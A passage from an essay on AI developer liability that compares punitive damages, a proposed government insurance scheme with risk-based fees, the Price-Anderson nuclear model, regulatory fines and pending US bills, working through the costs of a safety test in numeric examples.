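He also suggests changes to liability law. A developer that injures someone could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had not hired independent evaluators, or had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used. The extra damages could improve testing, because they would apply to injuries that a company can afford to pay for. Personal liability after a catastrophe is less promising, because directors' savings are tiny compared with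 the harm and most directors would expect to lose their shares and jobs even without it.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout proposes that the government insure developers against disasters that private insurers can't cover. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a risk-based fee for each training run. The government would charge this fee without waiting for an accident or having to prove anything in court. In the catastrophe example, an accurate fee would be $20 billion without the test and $10 billion with it, so any developer able to pay would run the test.

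The fee is in effect a tax on expected harm. Shavell (2011) concludes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that governments should use liability as fully as possible and add a tax only to make up for harm that victims wouldn't sue over. By the same reasoning, Trout's fee should cover the part of the harm that developers can't pay for, and ordinary lawsuits should deal with the rest.

To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers' own. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict how others would answer, and the government would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than predicted. If experts expected 15 percent of the group to call a risk high and 30 percent did, those who called it high would earn a bonus. In theory, this rewards honest answers even though nobody can check them. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so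 Trout suggests leaving out a company's own answers when calculating its fee. Even honest answers would be limited by what the experts know.

America's insurance system for nuclear accidents shows how a fee can fail to reward safety. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited power companies' liability, required them to buy insurance up to the limit, and left the public to bear much of the remaining risk. The government initially provided part of the cover itself and, according to Trout, charged each plant a fee based only on its maximum power output, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better methods. A fee based on that alone would have the same flaw, because testing a model wouldn't lower it. The fee would also have to reflect each developer's precautions.

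Congress later replaced most of the government's cover with a shared fund. Each large reactor now has its own private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors have to contribute. In 2024 the two layers together came to about $16 billion. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to payments of only about $71 million, and no accident has yet required the shared layer, so the system has never been tested by a real catastrophe. American nuclear power has a good safety record, but it also has very strict safety rules, so little of that record can be credited to the liability system.

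One feature of the shared fund worth copying is that every company has to pay for another's accident, which gives each a reason to make sure the others are careful. There are few enough frontier AI companies for them to watch each other closely. But $16 billion would still be far too small to compensate victims, since it is less than 0.1 percent of the harm in the $20 trillion example.

Weil opposes using Price-Anderson as a model for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can enforce safety directly and use liability mainly to compensate victims. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI model safe, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. This objection is strong against a cap on liability with no fee, but weaker against Trout's plan, which would charge developers for that risk in advance. Trout acknowledges that governments couldn't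 pay for an existential disaster either. For that risk, the fee could encourage caution but couldn't compensate anyone.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research. Developers have reason to leave this research to others because they can copy the results. The government would add more money to projects backed by several developers than to those backed by only one. Under the formula he recommends, a project with $1 million from each of four companies would receive another $12 million, while one with $4 million from a single company would receive nothing extra. Weil agrees that liability alone won't produce enough of this research and favours prizes and subsidies.

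### Fines that need no accident

A fine for failing to test can be thousands of times smaller than the harm from a catastrophe and still persuade a company to test, because the expected fine only has to exceed the cost of the test. If the chance of paying is 15 percent, a fine just above $1.3 billion would justify the $200 million test for a company with no other reason to run it. On the 2026 revenue estimates, the EU's maximum fine for neglected model testing is about $1.6 billion for Anthropic, which is enough. OpenAI's maximum is $1.05 billion, so its chance of paying would have to exceed 19 percent.

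The table compares the approaches for the company with $300 billion. Where a smaller accident matters, it assumes a 10 percent chance of one, with $10 million in ordinary damages.

| Rule | What the $200 million test saves the company | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $150 million | Skips |
| Ordinary liability and $10 billion of insurance, cheaper for companies that test | $155 million | Skips |
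| Ordinary liability and Weil's punitive damages | $1.15 billion | Tests |
| The same, with punitive damages limited to nine times ordinary damages | $150 million | Skips |
| State insurance with a fee based on the risk | $10 billion | Tests |
| State insurance with a fee based only on computing | Nothing | Skips |
| Ordinary liability and a $1.6 billion fine with a 15 percent chance of paying | $390 million | Tests |

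The limit on punitive damages has such a large effect because reducing the risk of a catastrophe would no longer reduce the award. The company would owe the same $90 million whether that risk was $10 billion or $20 billion.

Fines are much less useful when safety requires a long delay. Anthropic currently sells about $81 billion a year. If a new model would raise that by 20 percent, delaying it for a year would cost the company about $16 billion in sales. The estimated maximum fine of $1.6 billion is a tenth of that, partly because it is based on the lower sales total of about $53 billion for 2026. If the delay removed a 0.1 percent chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe, it would prevent $20 billion of expected harm. The company would still rather pay the fine, so a regulator would need the power to block the release.

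A fine also works only for tests that the regulator knows to require. Weil's argument is strongest here, because the threat of damages applies even to dangers that no rule mentions. His plan could reasonably supplement a legal minimum of testing, but it would be risky to replace that minimum with it. The plan depends on legal changes that he himself considers difficult, and on smaller accidents that may not happen before a catastrophic one.

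### Bills on developers' liability

American legislators have so far concentrated on smaller harms. Ramakrishnan reports that state legislatures and Congress have begun to consider and pass changes to AI developers' liability, mostly in response to cases such as suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people harmed by a defective AI system sue its developer under federal product liability law. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many lawsuits over how professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers published certain information about their models. Neither seems to have become law by December 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends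 on 3 January 2027 will have to be introduced again.

Neither bill would solve the problem of harm that exceeds a developer's assets. The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to win a case, but victims of a $20 trillion catastrophe could still collect only what the company had left. Damages under the Senate draft on a duty of care have the same limit, but the draft also lets the federal government block an unsafe model, which doesn't depend on what the developer can pay.
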